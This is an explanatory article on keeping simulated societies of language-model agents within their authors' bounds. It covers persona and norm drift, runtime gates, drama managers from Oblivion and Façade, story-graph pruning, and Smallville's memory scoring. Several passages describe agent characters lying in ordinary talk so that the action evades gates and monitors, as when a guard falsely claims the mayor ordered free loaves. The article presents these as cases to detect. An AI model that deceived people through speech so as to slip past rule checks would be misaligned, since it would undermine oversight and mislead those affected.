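# Keeping simulated societies of AI agents within the bounds their authors set

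## What an authored bound is and what can drift

A simulated society is a population of software characters that interact in a shared, persistent world, often for days or weeks, without a human writing their moves. Researchers build these societies to study groups or compare AI models, and game designers build them to populate their worlds. Many of the characters are now generative agents, whose speech and choices come from a language model working from a stored memory and a persona, the written description of who the character is and what it wants. Authored bounds are the limits that whoever sets up the world places on what may happen there and on what the characters may become. Drift is cumulative change that takes behaviour away from the authored starting point without any author choosing it.

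An invented town of ten characters, among them a baker and a guard, illustrates the basic ideas. The author has written a law against theft, has described the guard as strict and honest, and wants a fair on the tenth day. The program that runs the town keeps a record of what is true there, called the world state, which includes the number of loaves on the baker's shelf. The baker can tell a customer that the shelf is empty even when the world state records six loaves there.

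### How a character gets from one moment to the next

Park, Morris and colleagues set the pattern for such characters in *Generative Agents* (2023) with Smallville, a simulated town of twenty-five inhabitants. They wrote one paragraph about each inhabitant, and the program split it at the semicolons and stored each phrase as one of the character's first memories. The program then repeated the same loop for every character.

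Suppose a loaf disappears while the guard is standing at the bakery door. The baker *observes* this when the program passes the model a description of what is nearby. The program *stores* the observation in the baker's memory. It then *recalls* some older entries that bear on the moment (Smallville ranks them by recency, importance and relevance), because the full record is too long and would distract the model. The model uses these to draft a *plan*, perhaps to ask the guard about the loaf, and the program stores the plan in memory too. Finally, the baker *acts* when the model writes a sentence saying what the baker does and the program turns it into a change in the world.

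Park and colleagues caution that "plans" and "goes" are shorthand here, and that the characters have no genuine agency. The shorthand is convenient and harmless as long as readers remember the mechanism it describes.

Two features of the loop make drift possible. Characters observe each other's actions, so a single odd choice can enter several memories at once. The model also periodically writes general conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections, and the program stores these with the raw observations. If the baker's memory comes to include the sentence "the guard does not care about bread", later plans and reflections can build on it. The authored paragraph is the guard's entire memory on the first morning, but only a small part of it by the tenth day.

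### Norms, factions and personas

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that agents follow and expect of each other, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes human norms as the unplanned result of people's interaction. It also sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people conform when they expect others to conform and believe that others think they should.

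Suppose the guard once lets a hungry carter keep a stolen loaf, and two neighbours see it. A week later half the town is taking stale bread at closing time, the baker expects it, and a newcomer who offers to pay puzzles people. The law against theft has not changed. A legislature can rewrite a law, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has a comparably simple way to rewrite a norm. A simulation's author, unlike a legislator, can edit memories. But that would mean finding every entry in ten agents' memories that carries the expectation, and afterwards the town could hardly count as having run by itself.

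Norms are also harder to see than acts. The same entry recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, whose starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could ask them to share. Anyone counting shared meals would have found none, even though the norm of sharing was the reason they hunted alone.

Factions can drift while every norm stays the same. A faction is a lasting subgroup whose members side with each other against others. If the baker and the miller agree in one quarrel, that is only a temporary alliance. An alliance needs some form of memory to last, and some platforms provide one on purpose. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which each agent has a relationship record with labels for alliance, conflict and trust, so a grudge lasts between meetings without the model having to work it out again from raw memories. Even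 if a faction breaks no rule, the author may still object to it if the town was supposed to be friendly.

Finally, individual characters can drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as the progressive divergence of a model's behaviour from its assigned role. It cites earlier work for one mechanism, in which the original instructions lose weight as the conversation grows. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term goal drift for cases in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. For example, a guard whose goal is a peaceful town might reasonably adopt the subgoal of watching the bakery, then keep watching it while a fight breaks out in the square.

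These kinds of drift can cause one another. If the guard stops making arrests because everybody now treats stale bread as free, the change in the guard is an instance of normative drift, since the norms of the surrounding population caused it. The cause matters for repair because restating the persona may help a guard who has lost track of it over a long conversation, but if the town's norms changed the guard, restating it leaves those norms in place.

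### Four places to put a bound

Some notation makes the options easier to compare. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026) models an interactive story as a set of states *S*, a set of transitions *T*, and a function γ that gives the state following from *s* when transition *t* occurs. Transitions are either actions, which the player proposes, or events, which only the managing program can cause. The model has one player, but it takes only a small change to put the town's characters in the player's place.

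The easiest place to put a bound is the persona or prompt. The author writes "you never steal" and does not change γ. Theft remains possible in every state where it was possible before, and the sentence only makes the model less likely to propose it. Similarly, an agent's role description in *Emergence World* biases how the agent interprets its job without restricting what it can do.

A runtime gate changes γ itself by deleting the pair (*s*, *t*) from the function's domain, so trying to take an unpaid loaf leads to no next state and nothing happens. Akkil and colleagues stress that a failed precondition blocks the call regardless of what the agent reasons or asserts. Researchers working on rule-governed software agents had already named this regimentation. They contrast it with enforcement, which leaves the violation possible and punishes it afterwards. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood,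 Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares the two in a town of language-model agents.

Gates have drawbacks. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) observes that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy. *Governing Governance* (2017) objects that regimentation leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency, and that it assumes someone can build the hard constraint. In the town, a gate on taking other people's property would also stop the guard from grabbing the baker's bucket when the mill is on fire. Gates also cannot enforce bounds such as "Nobody goes hungry", which describes a state of the town and is not violated by any single action. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes the equivalent point about buildings, where a program can refuse a non-compliant command but the physical state may still violate its limit.

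Agents can also break bounds through speech. If the guard tells the baker, falsely, that the mayor has ordered six free loaves, and the baker hands them over, the log records the exchange as a gift. Akkil and colleagues class such acts as soft violations. They happen in ordinary talk and leave no record of a forbidden tool being used, so someone has to infer them from what the agents said.

A director is a component that watches the story and steers characters or events towards the author's aims. Clerc and colleagues define it as a function μ(*s*, *a*) = *t*, which takes the state *s* and the proposed action *a* and returns the transition *t* that occurs. That transition may be the proposed action or an event of the director's own. If the fair is a day away and there is no flour left, for example, the director might bring a merchant into town. Their indicators measure how much the director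 intervenes. Suppose a day has 40 steps and the characters propose actions in 36 of them. The director accepts 30 proposals, replaces six with events, and adds four events in the remaining steps. Events then make up 10 of the 40 transitions, a rate of 0.25, and the acceptance rate is 30 out of 36, or about 0.83. Neither figure measures whether the characters' choices affected the story, which Clerc and colleagues acknowledge for the acceptance rate.

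The boundary between director and gate depends on configuration. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes Concordia, a software library in which a Game Master, a role borrowed from tabletop role-playing, decides the outcomes of the characters' actions. A designer can let the Game Master's language model invent freely, hold it close to hard-coded rules, or choose something in between.

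The author can also leave a bound to institutions that the agents run. Emergence World has a town hall where agents draft proposals, and a proposal that wins 70% of the vote changes the rules, moves shared resources or sanctions someone. The author writes the procedure but gives up control over its results. Our ten characters could vote for a night watch, or they could vote that stale bread belongs to everyone, which would turn the norm into law through the author's own procedure.

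Most world authors cannot control how the language model is trained, so they choose a model and accept the dispositions it already has.

### Which changes the author wants

If an author put a gate on everything, nothing unplanned could happen in the town, and the simulation would be a needlessly complicated script. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) similarly question what running a simulation adds when its characters all behave alike and mathematics alone can give the outcome. (Their "boundary" is a limit on what researchers may conclude from a simulation, not an authored bound.) Akkil and colleagues observe that long interaction produces coalitions and useful norms as well as collusion and collapse. The same process produces all of these, so an author who switches it off to prevent collusion and collapse also loses the coalitions and useful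 norms.

The author also cannot list every acceptable story in advance. *Elsewise* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "story volume" for the space of possible storylines that an author shapes. A volume is closed if it holds a finite number of storylines, all arranged from material the author wrote, and open if the range is too wide to anticipate. Any world that generates text as it runs has an open volume, so its bounds have to be conditions that a story can meet or fail.

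Which conditions need to hold depends on what the town is for. Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three aims. An Evaluationist compares AI systems and needs the same conditions for each, a Dramatist wants a good story, and a Simulationist wants a faithful model of some real process. If a ring of bread thieves forms in the town, the Dramatist may welcome it. The Simulationist should leave it alone if its causes are plausible, since stepping in would spoil the model. The Evaluationist may want to measure the ring, provided that nobody helps it along in one run and not in another. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that a designer has to choose a primary goal for each scenario, and that choice determines which changes count as damage.

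Required scenes are the easiest thing for an author to specify. Clerc and colleagues call them islands, sets of states that the story should pass through, and score a run by the share of islands it reaches. If the author wants the fair and a public trial, and only the fair happens, the score is one half. They warn that a run can reach every island and still stray from what the author meant. The fair might take place, for example, with every stall selling stolen goods. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) points out the opposite error, that a measure counting only authored events penalizes an invented event even if it fits the story. The town's author therefore also has to specify what may happen between the islands. For instance, friendships and prices may change freely, but nobody may die by violence. The author must also decide what the law against theft means.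 The stale-bread custom breaks the law if no unpaid loaf may leave the shelf, but not if the law only forbids taking what the owner minds losing.

### Drift, faults and chance

A guard who ignores a theft on the ninth day may not have drifted. JCGM's *instrumental drift*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines drift as a "continuous or incremental change over time" in an instrument's readings. A kitchen scale that was 20 grams out when it left the shop has a fault, and one whose readings scatter around the right value is noisy, but neither problem is drift. The entry also excludes changes in the thing measured, so if there were fewer thefts in the town, fewer arrests are not evidence that the guard has drifted.

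In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) separate a character's instantiation, which is whether the agent expresses its assigned values when it first runs, from retention, which is whether it keeps them over repeated conversations. A guard who takes bribes on the first morning, contrary to the authored persona, has failed at instantiation rather than drifted. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) distinguishes drift from noise. Noise scatters around a stable mean, while drift changes the mean or the structure that defines it.

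*Drift No More?* (2025) offers a simple equation for long conversations that helps to keep these apart:

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*ₜ(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

*D*ₜ is the gap at turn *t* between the model's behaviour and a reference, which for the town would be the guard as written. The term *g* is a systematic push, *η* is a random nudge of limited size, and *δ* is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. A fault at the start makes *D*₀ greater than zero, while persistent drift comes from *g*. The term *g* can also pull back once the gap is large, in which case drift levels off.

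Chance alone can take a single town a long way, because each gap carries over into the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes how runs with identical set-ups diverge early and the difference then cascades, since the model conditions each new piece of text on what came before. Differences also spread between characters as they respond to one another. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which puts language models in charge of a simulated supply chain, attributes the contrast between its calm and chaotic games to the chain amplifying small early differences.

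The remedy is to run the town several times from the same start. Suppose an author runs ten copies and counts how often the guard overlooks a theft. If the rate is 40% on both the first day and the twentieth, the persona never took hold. If it rises from 5% to 35% in nearly every copy, something in the set-up is making the guard more lenient. The results are harder to interpret if half the guards turn lenient and half turn brutal, because the average strictness across copies barely changes even though every town has drifted from what its author wrote. The copies then show that no shared influence explains the direction of the drift, but that is little help to an author whose audience is watching only one of them.

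When a bound is under pressure in a particular world, it is worth finding out what held it or, if it slipped, who or what detected the slip first. A bound against theft may have held because of the guard's persona, or because a gate refused forty attempted thefts. If bread was plentiful and nobody tried to steal any, the run is no evidence for the bound. Suppose instead that the guard began to look away on the sixth day and a viewer pointed it out on the ninth. A monitor, meaning any process that reads the world's records to flag drift, could have found the problem on the evening of the sixth day by comparing the loaves gone from the shelf with the coins in the till. A monitor that read only the list of refused actions would have found nothing, because looking away is not an action that the program can refuse.

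## Rule-driven game worlds and drama managers

Game designers had to keep self-directed characters within bounds before language models could write dialogue. Those characters followed handwritten rules, which made their behavior easier to inspect, though not always easier to predict. Commercial studios mostly ran the characters in testing and fixed what went wrong. Academic researchers built drama managers, the older name for directors, and some wanted to guarantee before a story began that it would stay within bounds.

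### Goals instead of scripts in Oblivion

*The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a role-playing game that Bethesda Game Studios released in 2006, has more than a thousand characters. A system that Bethesda called Radiant AI runs their days. Ashley Cheng of Bethesda explained in an interview that the designers gave a character a general goal, such as "Eat at this city at 2pm", and the character then found the food and somewhere to sit, so the designers didn't have to script what every character did at every moment (Husemann, 2005, *Elder Scrolls IV*).

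Characters could share a set of instructions, which the developers called a package. GameBanshee's *The Elder Scrolls IV* quotes a developer named Carter, who once changed the lunch package by accident and found the whole town eating in the same place. Characters also had numbers for how much they liked the player and one another, and these could interact with other rules in ways that looked absurd. In PC Gamer's *After hearing the king of funny Elder Scrolls clips*, Bacon_, who makes videos about the game, says, for example, that a sufficiently famous player can be so well liked that characters who are supposed to attack stop for a friendly chat instead.

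The best-known trouble came from a quest for the Dark Brotherhood, a guild of assassins. The quest involves a merchant who sells skooma, a drug in the game. Emil Pagliarulo, who designed the guild's quests, recalled that in testing the player would arrive to find the merchant dead, because addicts from a nearby den had run out of skooma and killed the merchant to get more. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* reproduces this account, which is fairly good evidence because it comes from the quests' designer. The Escapist also describes a character who had leaves to rake but no rake and murdered somebody for one, but it names no witness, so the story is best treated as an anecdote.

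The addicts had wanted skooma from the start, so their goals had not drifted. The rules allowed them to kill for it. The quest's designer had assumed the merchant would survive until the player came, but no rule required it. Each character's rules could look reasonable when read alone, and the fault appeared only when the addicts and the merchant shared a world.

Pagliarulo wrote that the developers had to "consciously tone down" what the characters did, because some of it broke quests. The account does not list the changes. In principle a designer could remove the craving, give the addicts a supply, or stop them from killing for it, and each change would produce a quite different world. GamesBeat's writer thought that Bethesda had gone too far. After more than 200 hours with the released game, the writer could recall only one piece of unusual behaviour, a fight to the death between two archers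 in a forest. This is one player's memory, and a player sees little of what happens in so large a world, but it suggests that the changes made the game much less surprising.

The released game enforced some bounds at runtime. When GamesBeat's writer tried to sell the Amulet of Kings, which the main quest requires, and then to throw it into a bog, the game blocked both attempts. The game also marks certain characters as essential, and they fall unconscious instead of dying.

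The *Oblivion* team kept at least one unplanned behaviour instead of fixing it. In *Tales from the Edge of Oblivion* (Porter, 2006), Bruce Nesmith, a senior designer, described a unicorn that the designers had meant only as an opponent. A player who killed its minotaur guards without provoking the unicorn could ride it away, because the rules treated it as a horse. The team saw this in testing and liked it.

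PC Gamer's *Oblivion's forgotten goblin wars system* recounts how Kurt Kuhlmann built the system for one quest, in which two goblin tribes fight with a village caught between them, then extended it to all seven tribes. Each tribe has a sacred staff. If the player steals one, its owners send out a war party, and if the staff turns up in another tribe's lair, the two tribes go to war. The tribes' members and what they fight over are fixed in advance, so the factions cannot drift. The war party's route depends on where the player leaves the staff, so it may attack a settlement along the way without anyone at Bethesda having planned it.

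Nesmith later said that Radiant AI was more extensive but smoother in the next game, *Skyrim*, so players noticed it less. According to FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an "enormous" investment* (2025), when a player kills a character in *Skyrim*, a relative can take over the dead character's role or finish the quest. The game allows the death but gives the story another way to continue. Researchers had already worked out this idea more formally.

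### Narrative mediation

In 2003, Mark Riedl, C. J. Saretto and R. Michael Young described narrative mediation, a method for handling a human player who might spoil a plan that the other characters are carrying out. It needs a record of why each step in the plan is possible, so that a program can identify which actions would damage the plan.

*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* uses a notation that makes the bookkeeping clear. The world state *w* is a set of facts. An operation η has preconditions, which must be in *w* before it can happen, a set Add of facts that it makes true, and a set Del of facts that it makes false. Applying it gives

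Result(*w*, η) = (*w* \ Del) ∪ Add

The program removes the facts in Del and inserts those in Add. One example is a plan for the fair in the invented town from the previous section. On the morning before the fair, the miller has flour, the oven is intact and the mason has some bricks.

| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The miller has flour | The baker has flour | The miller has flour |
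| Bake | The baker has flour; the oven is intact | The baker has bread | The baker has flour |
| Open the fair | The baker has bread | The fair is open | Nothing |

A causal link runs from whatever makes a fact true to the later step that requires it. "The baker has flour" links Deliver to Bake, and "the baker has bread" links Bake to the opening of the fair. "The oven is intact" is true at the start, so its link runs from the initial state to Bake. An action threatens a link if it would make the fact false before the later step uses it.

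After the delivery, the carter, angry about the price of bread, tries to smash the oven with a hammer. This would make "the oven is intact" false before Bake, so the action threatens a link. The mediator, the program that guards the plan, can respond in two ways.

It can let the hammer fall and look for another plan, which the researchers call accommodation. The baker still has flour and the mason still has bricks. If the author has written a Repair operation that uses up the bricks to mend the oven, Repair, Bake and Open the fair form a new plan. The carter's anger has changed the story, and the fair still happens.

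If the mason has already used the bricks on a chimney, and the author has provided no other source of bread, no such plan exists. The mediator can then make the action fail, which the researchers call intervention. For example, the head flies off the hammer, so the oven survives and the original plan continues. *Oblivion*'s essential characters work similarly, while the relatives who take over in *Skyrim* are closer to accommodation.

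If the carter comes back with a new hammer after the bread is baked, the mediator does nothing, because the link protecting the oven ended when the Bake step used it. A permanent gate on smashing ovens would still block the carter, so mediation leaves characters more freedom than a gate does. Its weakness is that characters and the audience can see the interventions. They may take one broken hammer for bad luck, but after three they may begin to suspect the author.

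The mediator can prepare its responses before the story starts, but the number of replacement plans grows quickly with the number of disruptions it prepares for. If five actions could threaten a plan, and five more could threaten each replacement, then preparing for up to three disruptions in a row takes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 replacement plans. The mediator needs fewer plans if it makes some of these actions fail, for example by having a hammer break, but such failures then happen more often.

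### Façade's beats

Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern controlled their characters much more closely in *Façade*, an interactive drama they released in 2005. The player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is failing, and can type anything to them during the visit, which lasts about twenty minutes.

The drama consists of 27 beats, small units of action such as an argument over the decorating. Each beat contains material for both characters, including ways to react when the player interrupts. When a beat ends, the drama manager chooses the next. It considers only the beats whose preconditions hold, and of those keeps the ones with the highest priority. It scores each by how well it would move the tension along a curve that the authors drew in advance, then adjusts the scores by the authors' weights. Finally, it picks a beat at random, with better odds for higher scores. When the tension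 is supposed to rise, the manager will usually choose a quarrel over an offer of drinks.

Most of the control comes from the fact that Grace and Trip do little outside these beats. Unlike the skooma addicts, they cannot pursue a private goal across the evening, and they speak only lines that actors recorded. The player is harder to contain, so the program reduces whatever they type to one of a few dozen kinds of conversational act, such as agreeing, criticising or flirting, and the characters react to that. If the player behaves badly enough, Trip makes them leave, which enforces a bound within the story.

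This approach took a lot of labour. Mateas and Stern spent about five years building a drama that covers one evening with two characters in one apartment. A simulated town of ten characters, running for weeks, would use up its 27 beats during the first morning.

### Scoring the stories that could follow

Search-based drama management, which Joseph Bates proposed and Peter Weyhrauch developed in a 1997 thesis, relies instead on the author's judgements about whole stories. The author lists the important plot points, the orders in which they can occur, and the actions the manager may take, such as dropping a hint or delaying an event. The author also writes an evaluation function that scores any complete story. Before acting, the manager looks ahead at how the story might continue after each available action and picks the one with the best expected score.

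In the town, the author might give 8 points to a story in which the thief's trial comes before the fair, 5 if the fair comes first, and 2 if either is missing. The manager estimates the chances of these outcomes as 20%, 50% and 30% if it does nothing. The expected score is then

0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.7

If the mayor hints that a witness has come forward, the estimates change to 60%, 30% and 10%, and the expected score rises to 6.5, so the manager has the mayor give the hint. An author who dislikes heavy steering can also make the function penalize interventions. With a 2-point penalty for the hint, its score falls to 4.5, and the manager does not intervene.

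Scoring stories is a convenient way to express an author's preferences, but it works poorly for prohibitions. A story with a murder in it may still get the highest expected score if the rest of it is good enough, unless the author makes the penalty for murder too large for anything to offset. Even then, the drama manager can only choose the best move available, and every available move may carry some risk of murder.

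The result also depends on the estimates. If the hint instead frightens the thief into leaving town, it prevents the trial it was meant to secure. Without ordering rules, ten plot points can occur in 3,628,800 orders, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The author's rules exclude many of these, but unless the story is small, the manager still has to sample possible futures instead of checking them all.

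### Cutting forbidden endings out of the graph

Story-graph pruning is better suited to prohibitions. A story graph has a node for every possible state of the world and an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. In 2019, Stephen Ware and colleagues described a method that removes arrows for the characters' actions but not for the player's. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* summarises it as constraining the characters according to the long-term consequences of their actions.

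Because the program must leave the player's actions available, it sometimes has to remove another character's action well before any harm occurs. Suppose the author forbids any ending in which the carter dies. A guard could lend a crossbow to a visitor controlled by a human player, who could then shoot the carter. The program may not remove the shot, so it has to treat every state in which the visitor could fire as forbidden and remove the loan. The guard then never offers the crossbow, and the player never learns that the loan was possible.

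If the visitor arrives with a crossbow, the program has no loan to remove. It might keep the carter at home, but if the visitor can walk in there too, no pruning will make the carter safe. The method is useful because it shows the author this before anyone plays. The author can then take away the crossbow at the gates or accept that this ending is possible.

A simulated society without a human player is easier to keep within bounds in one respect, because the program controls every character and can block any action. But it can also block too many. If every interesting action a guard could take might eventually lead to a death, the guard will stand in the square and wait, which satisfies a limit on deaths but leaves the guard with nothing interesting to do.

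Pruned behaviour is less noticeable than a failed hammer because the character just does something else. But the graph can become too large to build. Ten characters who can each be in one of five places give 5¹⁰ arrangements, or nearly ten million, without counting what anyone owns. Twenty additional true-or-false facts raise the total to about ten trillion. The rules make some of these combinations unreachable, and an author can merge states that differ only in trivial ways, but a complete graph is realistic only for a small world.

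### Directing characters who may refuse

All three planning methods work best when the characters do what the plan requires. If the baker has goals and may decide not to bake, the manager can no longer count on that step. *Digital Storytelling for Competence Development in Games* (Santos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) adopts three conditions for this situation from the doctoral thesis of Ivo Swartjes, who based them on Mateas and Stern's work.

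Drama management has to be incremental, building on what has already happened without counting on a particular future. It has to be opportune, so the manager waits for a chance to pursue its aims and does not force events towards them. The story's goals have to be optional, because the characters may not cooperate and the simulation must be able to continue without reaching them.

In the town, an incremental manager would not script the trial on the first morning and hold everyone to it. If the guard caught a thief on the sixth day, an opportune manager might suggest a public trial to the mayor. If the author wrote the mayor to hate public speaking, the mayor might let the thief go with a warning. Under the third condition, the town then continues without a trial.

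Santos and colleagues turn these conditions into a negotiation. They built their system to train project managers, so its stories need to contain situations that teach something. Authors write cases, which are short story fragments that show, for instance, how a conflict begins. The drama manager compares recent events with the cases. To find more matches, it treats "talk with a person" as an instance of the more general "communicate with a person".

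When a match occurs and a character is about to act, the manager proposes actions and scores each for narrative interest. The software that runs the characters rates the same actions for believability. The manager compares the two ratings with a set of thresholds and picks an action. If none is acceptable, the character continues without the manager's influence. The manager can also suggest a goal, which the character adopts or rejects according to its values. If the manager suggests an event, the simulation blocks it if it would violate the rules.

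Their example is an office meeting. Adam wants to borrow Herb, who works for Bob. Bob is unhappy, but the drama manager suggests that he agree, because Herb may then do poor work for Adam out of loyalty to Bob, which would give the trainee a conflict to handle. The example shows how the parts fit together but gives no rate at which characters accept suggestions, so an author could not use it to predict how often a planned conflict will occur.

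Swartjes called this kind of control unreliable and considered that the price of having autonomous, believable characters. The price is reasonable for a goal like the trial. For a prohibition it is too high. "Nobody may die by violence" is not a bound if the manager can drop it whenever the characters disagree, so an author who means it needs a gate or pruning underneath the negotiation. (An author without a live audience has another option for the goals, which is to leave the town alone and search its log afterwards for a good story.)

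### What the guarantee covers

Given enough time and a correct model of the world, mediation and pruning can provide a stronger guarantee than any instruction in a persona. If a forbidden state is missing from the pruned graph, no sequence of the listed actions leads there. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the game allows but the model leaves out. *Oblivion*'s designers wrote the rules that made the unicorn rideable without realising it. If they had drawn up a story graph from what they believed about the game, it would have had no arrow for riding away, and a proof about the unicorn's whereabouts, though valid for that graph, would not have applied to the actual game.

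A larger gap is that the symbols leave out some facts. In the plan for the fair, the carter could leave the oven alone and tell the neighbours that the mayor has cancelled the event, a soft violation that does more damage than the hammer. Nobody comes, but the baker still bakes and the fair opens on time. No fact in the table has changed, so the mediator counts the plan as a success.

The author could add facts about what people believe. If ten characters may each believe or not believe twenty facts, the author needs 200 more true-or-false entries, which multiply the number of possible states by 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. These entries still leave out beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as what the baker thinks the miller believes. The author also needs a rule for how each thing a character might say changes each belief. A team might manage to write these rules for the few dozen conversational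 acts in *Façade*, but open conversation has no complete list of possible statements to write them for.

A manager can also fail to recognise trouble. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* defines a dead end as a state in which no operation is applicable, and one of its managers searches for repairs only in such a state. In a town where anyone can always take a walk, that search would never start, even if the flour were at the bottom of the river and the fair impossible. Checking whether the goal is still reachable would catch the problem, but it requires looking ahead, which takes more computation.

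Wang, Zhou and Ledo (2024) point out in *StoryVerse* that symbolic planning needs a knowledge base in formal language, with the preconditions and effects of every action, and that the work of building it limits how large and complex the plots can be. Letting characters act on their own also takes work. Santos and colleagues note that writers of emergent stories repeatedly adjust the characters until the wanted stories appear and the unwanted ones stop, which is roughly what Bethesda did with the addicts.

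In *StoryVerse* and other directors built on language models, the model does part of this writing. The older methods remain useful for facts an author can state exactly, such as who holds the flour or whether the carter is alive. These facts are easy to represent and check, and a gate or a planner can protect them no matter how persuasive the characters become.

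## Smallville and Project Sid: early towns run by language models

*Oblivion*'s designers could list what a character was able to do, but Park and colleagues built Smallville in 2023 without such a list. Its twenty-five inhabitants could attempt anything that the language model GPT-3.5 could put into a sentence, and that sentence depended heavily on which memories the program gave the model. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) described societies of up to a thousand agents that their company, Altera, had run inside the video game Minecraft.

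Newer models have replaced the ones both teams used, so the error rates are out of date, but researchers still use the designs. *Infected Smallville* (2025), for example, reruns the same town with GPT-4.1-mini to study how the threat of disease changes where characters go and whom they meet. It adds step-by-step reasoning to almost every model call and some hard-coded fallback options, such as visiting the park.

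### How a memory reaches the model

Smallville's program keeps each character's memories in a list called the memory stream. An entry holds a sentence, the time the program created it and the time the program last retrieved it. When a character has to react to something, the program gives every entry a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The full formula weights each term, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The raw recency score is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave when the memory was new. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking out a crush got an 8. For relevance, the model turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers, and the program calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher when the two texts are closer in meaning. Before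 adding the terms, the program rescales each one so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest 1.

Suppose the guard in the invented town sees a neighbour slip stale bread into a bag, and has only three memories to draw on.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard is strict and honest | 120 | 6 | 0.40 | 0 + 1 + 0.43 | 1.43 |
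| The baker laughed when the carter took stale bread | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 + 0.40 + 1 | 2.40 |
| The guard ate porridge | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 + 0 + 0 | 0.91 |

The memory of the baker's laughter ranks above the memory of the guard's own honesty. If the prompt had room for only one memory, it would contain the fact that people here find this sort of thing funny, but not that the guard is strict. Real prompts have room for many more memories, but a memory counts as recent again each time the program retrieves it, so memories the program uses often stay near the top of the ranking while neglected ones fall.

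Smallville partly protects the character its author wrote. Many of its prompts begin with a short summary of the character, and the program copies the name, age and innate traits into that summary unchanged. It regularly rewrites the rest from what it retrieves when it searches for the character's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress. An author who lists "strict" among the guard's traits therefore ensures that the word appears in every summary. If the word appears only in the opening paragraph, it may be left out, because the search also covers everything that has happened since.

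Reflection works on the same stream. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program shows the model the latest 100 memories and asks for three questions it could answer from them. The program retrieves memories for each question, then asks the model for five conclusions, each citing the numbers of the entries that support it. In one test, a student named Klaus Mueller was asked to pick someone to spend an hour with. Without reflections, he chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often, but with them he chose Maria Lopez, who shares his interest in research. Because each conclusion cites its evidence, an author can trace a strange belief back to its source, even through several layers of earlier conclusions.

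Planning keeps an agent from repeating what it has just done. If the program only asks the model what Klaus should do right now, he eats lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. The program therefore has the model draft the day in five to eight parts, then break these into hours and finally into steps of five to fifteen minutes. As the day goes on, the model decides whether each new observation calls for a change of plan.

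### A party and an election

Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days, which took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, knew she was going to hold a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor. When the researchers asked the characters at the end, thirteen of the twenty-five knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers checked each of these answers against the character's memory stream and found the conversation it came from. The share of the 300 possible pairs of characters who knew each other rose from 16.7% to 74%.

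Isabella invited twelve characters and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three gave reasons, including a painter who said an upcoming show was keeping them busy. The other four said in interviews that they were interested, but they had made no plan to go. Smallville had no director to remind them, so the party was an optional goal in the sense of the previous section and could easily have failed.

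The authors gave Isabella the intention to hold the party, its date and hours, and a job where she would meet people. They also wrote Maria's crush on Klaus, which led her to invite him. For the election, they wrote in John Lin's opening paragraph that he and his colleague Tom Moreno like to discuss local politics, and the two did discuss Sam's chances. The authors did not write the invitations, the decorating or the absences.

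*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose latest version covers 576 studies of simulated societies, counts an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. In one of the audit's reruns, deleting a line that told agents to show confirmation bias cut the share who believed a fake news story from 56% to 33%. Six language models acting as judges found steering in about half of the prompts overall, although their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human coders.

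The authors gave Isabella the intention to hold a party. Without it, Smallville would have run normally with no party, so the run is poor evidence that characters will come up with one by themselves. It is better evidence that they can spread news of a party, since nobody scripted who would tell whom.

### Removing parts of the architecture

To find out which parts of the architecture mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of the run and asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability. Each person compared answers from the full architecture, three reduced versions of it, and crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the character's life and answered in its voice. The researchers converted the ranks into ratings using TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games in which a higher number means more wins.

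| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. *LLMs Get a Life*, a commentary published by DeepLearning.AI, asks whether the characters had surpassed people at acting human or the method was at fault. The method is more likely at fault. The crowdworkers were not actors or writers, and the researchers had to replace four of the twenty-five sets of answers, which were incoherent or out of character.

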